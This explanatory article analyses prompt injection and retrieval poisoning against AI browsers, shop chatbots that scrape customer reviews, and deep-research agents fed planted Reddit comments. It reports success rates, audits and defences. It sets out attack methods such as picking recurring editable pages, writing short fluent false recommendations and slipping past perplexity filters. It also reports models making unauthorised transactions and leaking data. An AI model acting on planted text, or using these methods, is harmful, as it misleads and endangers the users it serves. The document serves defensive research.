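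OpenAI has relied heavily on adversarial training, in which an automated attacker writes planted instructions and the model learns to resist them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI gave its AI browser, Atlas, a model trained this way, after internal testing uncovered a new class of attacks. Microsoft uses an injection detector and a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart for the model. Spotlighting a whole web page has the same limitation as other labels.

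Anthropic's browser extension also asks for confirmation before it publishes or buys anything or shares personal data. Willison (2025) called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but he didn't think it reasonable to expect users to make good decisions about these risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when to stop and ask the user. The tests used realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, they fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Because these tests measure unintended behaviour in general, they are only indirect evidence about comments. They suggest that a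 confirmation policy is better at preventing purchases than leaks, perhaps because purchases are easier for a model to identify as needing confirmation.

### Newer models resist better

The best-known public test since then used email. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address, told it to keep the contents of one file secret, and invited strangers to try to extract them. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports that after three days Fiu had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and had not revealed the secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports a later total of 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

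This is impressive, particularly since Fiu's security instructions were only 15 lines long. But the test was in some ways easier than reading a comment section. Fiu's instructions named the file that people would ask about and warned it against orders in emails. Almost every email was an attack, and after about 500, Fiu noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked suspicious, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant summarising a web page usually has no such warning, and it can't skip the page.

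Irarrázaval adds that most people tried once and did not build a longer exchange, and that subtler attempts, such as fake support tickets, came closer to working. He suspects a weaker model would have failed.

Opus 4.6 did much worse when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. So the email challenge can't show that Opus 4.6 resists planted instructions in general.

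Later models resist prompt injection considerably better. The table combines the results for Opus 4.6 with figures from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from OpenAI's system card. Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks and tests models against them.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
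|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

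The safest comparisons are between two models from the same company, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, or Sol and Astra. Gray Swan's set of attacks has changed over time, and companies can test with different safeguards, so the table does not prove that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Comparison was even harder in the spring of 2026. A VentureBeat survey found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of task, OpenAI published a single score for one kind, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini models.

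Opus 5 also did well as a browser agent, the setting closest to the Comet test. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026.

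OpenAI's own automated tests show a similar improvement. Only 0.21% of indirect attacks on Astra succeeded, down from 3.77%.

Another OpenAI test comes closer to user-generated content. The researchers gave each model a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board, where posts contained instructions to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often a model would follow such instructions on an ordinary forum. The posts were also meant to look like messages from other AI agents, which may affect models differently from a reader's comment.

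### What a low success rate guarantees

A run of failures puts a limit on how often similar attacks would work. If each of the 6,000 emails had the same independent chance of success, the lack of any leak suggests that this chance was below about one in 2,000. The 129 browser scenarios support a weaker claim, because even if 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss all of them about 7% of the time.

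Both calculations depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test, but attackers can keep looking for a method that nobody has tried. Willison makes this point about the email challenge and still advises against using an assistant where a planted instruction could cause irreversible damage.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a successful attack, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in about 99% of cases. The measured figure was 63%. Evidently, attacks in some scenarios fail after almost any number of attempts, while attacks in others succeed quickly, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

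One comment can reach many assistants. If 10,000 people asked for a summary of the same page, and each summary were an independent draw at Astra's average success rate of 0.21%, the comment would succeed about 21 times. But the same average could mean that almost all comments fail every time and a very few succeed often. An attacker with an ordinary account can privately try different wordings on the same assistant and post the one that works, so the average is a poor guide to how often that comment would succeed.

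The published figures overstate the danger in one respect. Each rate covers only the runs in which the attack reached the model, and a real comment may never reach it. In the Comet and ChatGPT tests, the model was almost certain to read the comment because the user had asked about the page that contained it.

The figures also cover only some kinds of harm. Gray Swan's scenarios test whether planted instructions can make an assistant steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. An assistant could pass all of them and still repeat the false £90 price from the Otterbank page. Researchers have separately tested AI browsers with false reviews.

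### AI browsers in 2026

AI browsers could still be tricked into revealing sensitive data in the summer of 2026. The security company LayerX did this by making the request look like part of a game with its own rules. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of their makers had not yet fixed the problem. The six included Atlas and Comet, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). Atlas had received its adversarially trained model half a year earlier. LayerX published its results before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released, so the results don't show how well those models would resist the attack.

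OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas as a separate browser and moved its browsing features into other products. It told users that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Atlas had lasted less than a year, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

Other companies have put agents into browsers that people already use. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack in September on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. The attack uses a malicious browser extension, which requires far more access than a comment does. But the list of products shows how common these agents have become, and all of them can open pages that contain text written by strangers.

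OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It advises people to give agents specific instructions and avoid granting broad access, according to Fortune. Limiting access would have helped against both of the 2025 attacks, but specific instructions might not have, since the users in those tests had asked only for a summary of one page.

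## Customer reviews read by a shop's own chatbot

Comet and ChatGPT help the person reading a page, but many online shops also run their own chatbots to answer customers' questions about products, delivery and returns. If a shop's chatbot reads its reviews, a visitor can post a review that changes what the chatbot tells customers about the shop.

Small businesses often add a chatbot with a plugin, ready-made software that connects a website to a commercial language model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl and on 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. They left out the larger customer-service platforms, which they considered less prone to these problems.

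### How reviews enter the knowledge base

A general language model has no information about a particular shop's stock or prices, so the plugin has to supply it. The owner can write answers by hand or upload documents, but many plugins also offer a scraper, which copies text from the shop's pages. The plugin usually stores this text in a searchable knowledge base and retrieves passages from it for each customer's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some plugins skip the search and copy a whole document, or the page the customer is viewing, into the model's context.

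Kaya and colleagues set up each plugin on a test site and tried the scrapers on real web pages. The scrapers mostly removed the HTML and kept all the visible text. A product page often shows reviews below the owner's description, and 15 of the 17 plugins added both to the knowledge base as the same kind of text.

Many of the plugins then gave the reviews too much authority. AI companies train their models to give the most weight to system messages, which normally hold the developer's instructions, and the least to tool output. Seven of the 15 plugins put retrieved text into system messages, so a stranger's review had the same status as the shop owner's instructions. Only one plugin labelled it as tool output. The seven accounted for nearly three-quarters of the websites in the April 2025 count. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers inferred the message type by questioning the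 chatbot, so these counts are less certain than the scraping result.

Once a review is in the knowledge base, it can affect every customer whose question retrieves it. Deleting it from the product page doesn't help until the page is scraped again. Only two of the 15 plugins showed the owner which passages the chatbot had retrieved. With the others, an owner who noticed a strange answer would have had trouble finding the review that caused it.

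### How many shops had already taken in reviews

Kaya and colleagues audited 100 online shops to see how often this happens on real sites. They chose the shops at random from e-commerce sites with a working chatbot from the most widely used plugin. They asked each chatbot up to five questions about existing reviews, such as why a named customer had complained about a product. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing themselves.

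| Group | Shops | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 100 | |
| Accept reviews or comments | 41 | A visitor can submit text |
| Display them on product pages | 36 | A scraper could copy that text |
| Chatbot gave details from them | 13 | The text had reached the model |

Each group is part of the one above it. The 13 shops make up 13% of the sample, but 36% of the shops that displayed reviews. The paper's summary gives the result as about 13% of e-commerce websites. That is too broad, because every shop in the sample had a chatbot from the same plugin. With only 100 shops in the sample, the true share among sites using that plugin could plausibly be from 8% to 21%.

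The 13 cases show exposure, but none of the figures shows a successful attack. The audit counted shops rather than runs, so it doesn't show how often a review comes up when customers ask ordinary questions. Thirteen is probably an undercount, because several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers and the researchers stopped after five questions.

### Tests with a planted instruction

The researchers tested attacks on a simulated shop. They copied 35 product pages from a company that sells reusable water bottles and planted an instruction in a comment on one of them. The instruction was to search for a rival brand and show the customer the results. The chatbot had a web search tool, which some real shops also enable. A simulated customer then asked about the product. The attack counted as successful only if the chatbot ran that search and included links from the results in its answer.

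The study tested 11 models with several ways of inserting the retrieved text and different system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot. The table shows how many attacks succeeded in ten runs under two common kinds of system prompt, a loose one and a strict one that forbids unrelated tasks.

| Model | Loose prompt, review added to system prompt | Loose prompt, review labelled as tool output | Strict prompt, review added to system prompt | Strict prompt, review labelled as tool output |
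|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| All models | 44 of 110 | 14 of 110 | 37 of 110 | 7 of 110 |

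Labelling the review as tool output made more difference than using a stricter prompt. With the loose prompt, the label cut the success rate from 40% to 13%, while the stricter prompt without the label cut it only to 34%. Adding the review to the system prompt was especially dangerous with some of the more capable models, which Kaya and colleagues attribute to these models' greater ability to follow system prompt instructions. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern.

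With only ten runs for each setting, a zero doesn't prove that a model is safe. The researchers also worded the comment so that retrieval would find it. The results are therefore close to the success rate among runs in which the planted text reached the model.

All 11 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra resist planted instructions much better in other tests, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a shop that uses a newer model. But a newer model may help less if the plugin presents a review as part of the owner's instructions, which the model is trained to obey.

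It is also unclear which models shops use. The researchers asked live chatbots when their training data ended, a common way to identify a model, but the answers were unreliable. Many owners seem to pay little attention to their chatbots. In a check of 200 websites in September 2024, only 125 had a working chatbot. Some had failed because the owner's account had run out of credit or the provider had withdrawn the model.

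### How one review could change the returns policy

Suppose Otterbank Cycles also sells parts online, and its returns page gives customers 30 days to send back an unused item. A visitor claims in a review of a bicycle light that the shop now accepts returns only within seven days and charges £15 for each one. The scraper copies both the returns page and the review into the knowledge base.

A customer later asks the chatbot how long they have to return a light. The passage with the review mentions both returns and lights, while the returns page never mentions lights, so the review passage may well rank first. If the plugin retrieves only that passage, seven days is the only figure the model receives. If it also retrieves the returns page, the model receives two conflicting answers and may have no way to tell which came from the shop.

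The customer reads the answer in the shop's own chat window, so they have little reason to doubt it. They might give up on a valid return or buy the light elsewhere. A review could also falsely claim that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. If the chatbot repeats the claim, the staff have to explain the mistake to an angry customer.

The common precaution of telling a chatbot to answer only from the information supplied to it may make this worse. Several of the system prompt templates that Kaya and colleagues found on live sites include this instruction. It should reduce invented answers, but the false review is part of the supplied information, so a chatbot that repeats it is following the instruction.

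This example involves a planted claim, and the study tested only planted instructions. It didn't test answers about shop policies either, so there is no success rate for this case.

The shop can make such a review harder to post by accepting reviews only from people who bought the product, so an attacker would have to buy a light first. *Product Reviews*, the manual for WooCommerce, a widely used WordPress shop system, describes a setting for this. WooCommerce can also mark buyers' reviews "verified owner". A human who sees this label next to a review understands it to mean the owner of the light, but a model reading scraped text might take it to mean the owner of the shop.

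### Keeping reviews out

The simplest remedy is to keep reviews out of the knowledge base. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about returns from company documents. It rates the risk of planted instructions in those documents as low, but only assuming they don't include product reviews. Without reviews, the text comes from employees, and the company can trace any suspicious passage to its author.

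Some chatbot systems let site owners exclude parts of a page. Zendesk, a customer-service platform, has settings to keep or remove elements that the owner identifies with a CSS selector, a pattern that matches labels in the page's HTML. Cloudflare's *Content selectors* describes a similar way to choose which elements its AI search tool stores. The tool removes parts such as headers and footers by default, but *Content selectors* doesn't mention reviews. The chatbot company Boei also removes some content automatically, but its *Website content filters* warns that blog comments can get through the default filter.

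Owners therefore need to know about the problem and set up the filter themselves. Listing the parts to keep is probably safer than listing the parts to remove. If a redesign changes the labels, a filter that keeps only product descriptions will stop finding the descriptions, and the owner will soon notice that the chatbot can't answer questions. After the same redesign, a filter that removes reviews will let them back in without any obvious sign.

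A new filter may also leave old text in place. Boei's *Exclude Sections From Training (CSS Filters)* explains that a filter applies to a page only when it is next crawled, and a normal update may skip pages that haven't changed. An owner who adds a filter after an incident has to force a new crawl of the affected pages.

Kaya and colleagues built a tool, UGCBuster, that finds the reviews automatically. It groups a page's text by its position in the HTML, then uses a language model to pick out the groups that look like user-generated content, based on clues such as usernames and dates. In a test on 30 pages, three from each of ten shops, it found every section of user-generated content and wrongly flagged one other section, for about five cents a page. That is cheap for a small shop, but the test was small and none of the pages contained text designed to fool the tool.

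The researchers reported the risk from scraped reviews to the makers of two plugins, including the most widely used one, but neither had addressed it by the time of the paper. A shop owner whose plugin has no filter can turn off the scraper and upload product descriptions and policies by hand. This takes more work, and the chatbot can no longer use reviews to tell customers, for example, that several buyers found a jacket too small.

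### Storing reviews separately

A shop that wants its chatbot to use reviews could store them separately from the shop's own text and record who wrote each one. The chatbot would then search only the shop's text to answer questions about returns, but could also search the reviews to answer questions about customers' experiences.

Labelling text by its source gives limited protection on its own. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tagged each part of the context by its source and scanned retrieved passages for known attack phrases. Together these measures cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 51.8%. Adding a filter on users' messages and a check on the chatbot's answers cut it to 11.3%. Of the 32 attacks that still worked, eight used retrieved text containing mild suggestions that didn't look like orders.

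These figures provide little evidence about reviews specifically. The tests used GPT-4o and two small open models, combined attacks by users with attacks through documents, and drew on a knowledge base that contained no reviews. The tags also rank all retrieved text above the customer's own message and allow the model to use that text as a source of facts, so the false returns period would count as legitimate reference material.

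*Design Patterns* suggests a stricter method for summarising reviews. A separate model reads each review on its own and only fills in fixed categories, such as whether the product is easy to use. The system then combines the results. An instruction planted in one review can affect how the system records that review, but not the others. A dishonest reviewer can still praise or criticise the product. The summary would leave out the false claim about returns unless the shop had created a category for returns, but it would also leave out any useful information that didn't fit a category.

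### Limiting what the chatbot may do

Owners can also give the chatbot fewer tools. One plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots among its users with active tools. Web search was the most common ready-made tool, and 42 chatbots had tools built by the site itself, for tasks such as tracking orders. The attack in the simulated shop depended on web search, so it would have failed on a chatbot without that tool.

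If the chatbot needs a tool, the owner can restrict how it uses that tool. The researchers had a language model rewrite the tool instructions with explicit rules against misuse, which reduced attack success by 40–75%. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that it was still unclear whether its defences would withstand attackers who adapted to them. Firmer limits should be built into the shop's software. For example, *Design Patterns* recommends giving the chatbot no access to other customers' data during a session, whatever a message tells it to do.

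The shop can prevent false answers about returns by not letting the model write answers to those questions. Giving the chatbot fewer tools doesn't prevent them. *Design Patterns* describes a chatbot that matches each question to one of a list of approved requests and carries out that request. For a question about returns, the request could display the shop's returns page. The customer might have to read a few paragraphs to find the 30-day limit, but a review couldn't change what the page says.

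## One forum comment and many research reports: the Cornell Tech study

A deep-research agent is an assistant that runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. It reads dozens of pages, while a shop's chatbot mostly reads one website. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues, three researchers at Cornell Tech, reported that a single false comment often doesn't get lost among those dozens of pages, because the agent's searches keep returning the same few pages and anyone can add text to some of them.

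The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They chose the topics at random from a larger set of topics on which people want advice or recommendations, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms for user-generated content. More than half of those pages came from Reddit for each agent.

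| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 18.9% |

STORM and Co-STORM were about as likely to cite user-generated pages as any other pages they found. Zhang explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article from a government website.

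The researchers counted pages by domain, using a list of eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The list leaves out reviews on shop pages, comments under news articles and forums with their own domains, so these figures may understate how much text from strangers the agents read. But it includes every YouTube page, where a stranger can only comment under someone else's video.

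### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues measure how often a page comes back with a recurrence score, which is the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves that page. If Q is the set of questions and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, the score of a page u is:

ρ(u) = (number of questions q in Q for which R(q) contains u) ÷ (number of questions in Q)

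OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video has a score of 1. A thread retrieved for three of the 11 questions would score 0.27. The score measures only how often the agent retrieves a page. The agent may still cut the page off before the relevant part, or read that part and not use it.

STORM had 163 user-generated pages that each appeared in its search results for at least two questions on the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. Questions about cancelling an Xfinity internet contract produced the most of these pages, including 48 of STORM's 163. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced one for STORM and none for the other two, probably because health authorities and similar sites fill those results.

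STORM and Co-STORM also had 37 recurring pages in common, so a comment on one of those pages could affect users of both agents. However, the two agents share much of their code, and all three agents got their results from Google through the same service.

The recurrence is also less surprising given how the researchers made the questions. They started with one to three questions per topic and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. In seven of the 11 topics, all 11 questions are versions of a single question. The results therefore show that a page recurs when people phrase the same request differently, which is what an attacker who can't predict the phrasing needs. They are weaker evidence that one page would reach people who want to know different things.

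### A test without live posts

The attack, which the researchers call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), has three stages. The attacker searches for a topic and notes which editable pages keep appearing. They write a short passage that promotes something and fits the page's tone. Then they post it as a comment or an edit and wait for the search engine to index it.

Posting false recommendations on real forums would have misled real people, so the researchers built a simulation called GeoStorm that sits between the search engine and the agent. The agent runs real searches, and GeoStorm adds the planted text to the results only if they include the target page. The attacker therefore can't force the agent to find the page.

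In the main test, the agents read only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks their simple download method. GeoStorm added about 13 words to the end of the snippet.

For the questions about Mexican food near Austin, the researchers invented a restaurant, Sol Azteca, and added a one-sentence recommendation for it to the snippet of a thread in Reddit's Austin food forum. Without that sentence, Co-STORM recommended several real restaurants, including Matt's El Rancho. With it, its report still began with Matt's El Rancho but also described Sol Azteca as highly recommended, citing the Reddit thread.

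The citation makes this more misleading because it points to the thread, not the comment, so a reader would probably assume that the forum's members like the restaurant. The sentence is a planted claim worded like a tip for other diners. The invented names also made the results easy to interpret, because no report named an invented product or business unless the altered text had reached the agent.

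The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the target pages by observing what the agents retrieved for the test questions, whereas a real attacker would have to rely on their own searches. They also had access to 80% of each topic's questions when they wrote the planted text. GeoStorm always put that text into the snippet, but a real search engine selects only a line or two of a page to show, so a new comment in a long thread might never appear there.

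In one respect, the test was harder than a real attack might be, because GeoStorm put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. A real commenter could sometimes get a more prominent position.

### What the 38–51% figure means

A report names the invented restaurant only if the altered page reaches the agent (exposure) and the agent then uses the planted text. Zhang and colleagues report the second step as a conditional rate, the share of runs with exposure in which the attack works.

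Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6% of runs when the researchers changed one page per topic. In 50.6% of those runs, its report named the invented product or business. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%

The researchers also tried altering three pages, and every page the agent retrieved from one community, such as a subreddit (a forum within Reddit).

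| Agent | What the researchers altered | Exposure | Conditional mention rate | Overall mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | One community | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | One community | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
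| | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| | One community | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The widely quoted 38–51% is the success rate for one altered page after the agent has retrieved the altered text. The overall rate was 22–37%. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* states this condition, but Digitalic's *Bastano 13 parole a dirottare la ricerca AI verso le truffe* omits it and reports that the technique works in 38–62% of cases.

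The paper's abstract makes this mistake easy, because it gives 38–51% as the share of generated reports that cite the planted content. In the results table, that range is the share of exposed runs in which the report mentions the invented name. The introduction also limits the figure to exposed runs.

The conditional rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how readily an agent accepts what it reads. The overall rate is closer to the risk for a user, but it doesn't account for moderation or for which text the search engine shows in its snippet. If only half of such comments survived moderation and appeared in the snippet, Co-STORM's overall rate would fall from 30.7% to about 15%.

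The researchers counted any report that contained the invented name, whether or not the report recommended it. In the examples they print, the agents do recommend it.

### Why the three agents differ

Co-STORM simulates a conversation between several experts and stores what they find for the final report. In the snippet test, it stored every retrieved snippet without checking its quality and cited the altered page in every exposed run. But its reports named the invented product or business in only about half of those runs, so the last step, in which the model selects what to write, gave some protection.

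STORM researches each question from several perspectives and retrieves more than twice as many pages as Co-STORM. Its simulated experts sometimes left out the planted text, and it cited the altered page in 72.5% of exposed runs. STORM still had the highest overall mention rate because its additional searches found the altered page more often.

OmniThink splits its sources into passages and gives the model only the three that best match each section of the report. A planted sentence therefore reaches the model only if its passage ranks among the top three for a section. This selection probably explains why OmniThink had the lowest conditional rates.

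It may also explain why altering a whole community didn't make the attack on OmniThink more effective. Exposure rose to 86.4%, but the overall mention rate was slightly lower than with a single altered page. The share of exposed runs in which OmniThink cited an altered page also fell, from 60.0% to 46.2%. The agent may have discarded many of the additional threads because they were less relevant to the question.

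### Text length, full threads and topic

The researchers tested different text lengths on the questions about cancelling Xfinity. With about eight words, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time but named the invented service in only 15% of exposed runs. That share rose to 72% with about 13 words and 100% with about 21. Over the same lengths, STORM's rate rose from 43% to 67% to 89%, while OmniThink's stayed between 25% and 50% with no clear pattern.

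Zhang and colleagues conclude that a few words are enough to get a text cited, but that the text must contain a complete thought before the model will repeat its recommendation. Lengthening the text beyond about 20 words brought little or no further gain. Triedman told 404 Media that a short text is especially convincing when it resembles the user's question, because many models treat similarity as a sign of accuracy. The length test can't confirm this, since shortening a text also changes how closely it resembles the question.

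These percentages are rough. At 13 words, the length test gave conditional rates of 72% for Co-STORM, 67% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink. The main test, which used planted text of about the same length on the same topic, gave 41%, 44% and 62%. Because such similar tests differ by up to 31 points, a ten-point gap between agents or text lengths on one topic means little.

#### Full threads

Some agents can read complete Reddit threads. To imitate them, the researchers took threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each target thread, which typically had about 1,000 words. They altered up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

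| Agent | Exposure | Conditional mention rate | Overall mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues altered three pages in this test, but they compare these conditional rates with the snippet test in which they altered one, and find little change for Co-STORM. Compared with the three-page snippet test, the conditional rate fell by 9 to 12 points for every agent, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The rest of the thread evidently diluted the planted text, but not enough to make the attack fail.

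This version may be more realistic for agents that can download threads. The comment can be anywhere in the text the agent reads and doesn't have to appear in the search snippet.

#### Topic

The topic affected both exposure and the conditional rate. Exposure was high for dating apps, brunch and cancelling Xfinity, which people discuss a lot on social media, and close to zero for the general questions about supplements.

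In exposed runs, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance company 67% of the time, STORM 100% and OmniThink 45%. The rates for an invented cryptocurrency were lower, at 30%, 0% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues think an unfamiliar roadside service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while the model treats an unknown investment more cautiously.

The rates were also low for the vacuum cleaner questions, at 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM. Scepticism may have less to do with this, because the questions compare two named products and leave little room for a third. Most topics had only 11 questions, so the figures for individual topics are based on few runs.

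### The supplement questions

A further experiment with 460 questions suggests that health topics are vulnerable, at least when they involve less established substances, even though exposure on general supplement questions was low.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that by early June, companies selling peptides were spamming a biohacking forum on Reddit to influence ChatGPT and Google. After the Cornell study became public, a supplements forum recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then used GeoStorm to estimate how much damage such an attack could do.

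The researchers took the questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, how much to take, or whether they could combine it with something else. The posts mentioned compounds from a list the researchers had compiled by hand. The list included experimental peptides and prescription drugs, such as metformin and rapamycin, that some people take in the hope of living longer. A language model rewrote each post as one clear question, keeping any doses, illnesses and other medicines the person mentioned.

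With one altered page, the agent's report recommended an invented compound about 10% of the time. This is lower than the overall rates in the main test, but the potential harm is greater than from a bad restaurant tip, because these people were asking about substances they might swallow or inject. Nobody could buy the compound in the test because it didn't exist, but a real attacker would presumably sell something under that name.

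These questions are also more realistic than the reworded ones in the main test, because each began with a different person's problem. The researchers chose compounds with little formal evidence behind them, so the agent may find few official pages to weigh against forum threads. That probably explains why the risk is higher than for "best supplements for weight loss."

### Blocking user-generated sites

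An agent could ignore every search result from platforms where anyone can post. The researchers tried this with Co-STORM, excluding the eight platforms on their list. They ran all 176 questions without planted text to see whether the reports got worse.

| Average per question | Normal | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
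| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

According to the abstract, this defence degrades report quality. But the measured loss was 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the paper calls the effect on its measures negligible.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their measures don't detect well what blocking removes. A small language model scored quality on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the researchers think the score mostly reflects how well the agent's model combines its sources. The diversity measure compares the sources' embeddings and doesn't fully capture the difference between a first-hand account and an official page.

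That is plausible, since a report on brunch in Detroit could score well for depth and still send people to mediocre restaurants that only locals know to avoid. But a depth score can't detect that harm, so the claim that blocking makes reports worse remains unproven. A better test would be to ask people who know Detroit which report they would rather follow.

Blocking would have stopped the attack in these tests, but the list covers only eight platforms. The false comment on the Otterbank article would still get through, because a local news site isn't on the list. If the agent blocked every website with a comment section, it would lose access to much of the press.

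### Filtering the text and checking the report

A less drastic defence is to have a language model check each source for signs of manipulation before the agent uses it. Checking only pages from the eight platforms would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for checking only the eight platforms.

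They estimated the cost of this check but not its accuracy, which is probably the harder problem. The screening model would have to distinguish a false restaurant tip from a genuine one, often using only the tip itself. A planted claim like this one contains little that an injection detector would flag.

#### Fluency

Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used automatically optimised text that looked garbled. A filter can catch such text because its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, is higher than that of fluent text.

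The researchers compared 300 altered snippets with 300 clean ones of similar length, using perplexity and two related measures. The altered snippets scored as more fluent on all three measures because a language model had written the planted text. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. Given one altered and one clean snippet, it would pick the altered one about 62–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would also penalise anyone who writes clearly or uses a chatbot to improve a post. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined 520 Reddit pages that AI search engines had cited and rated 61 of them (12%) as very likely AI-written, though nothing in that figure suggests they were attacks. An attacker could avoid a reversed filter by writing the sentence by hand.

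#### Comparing reports

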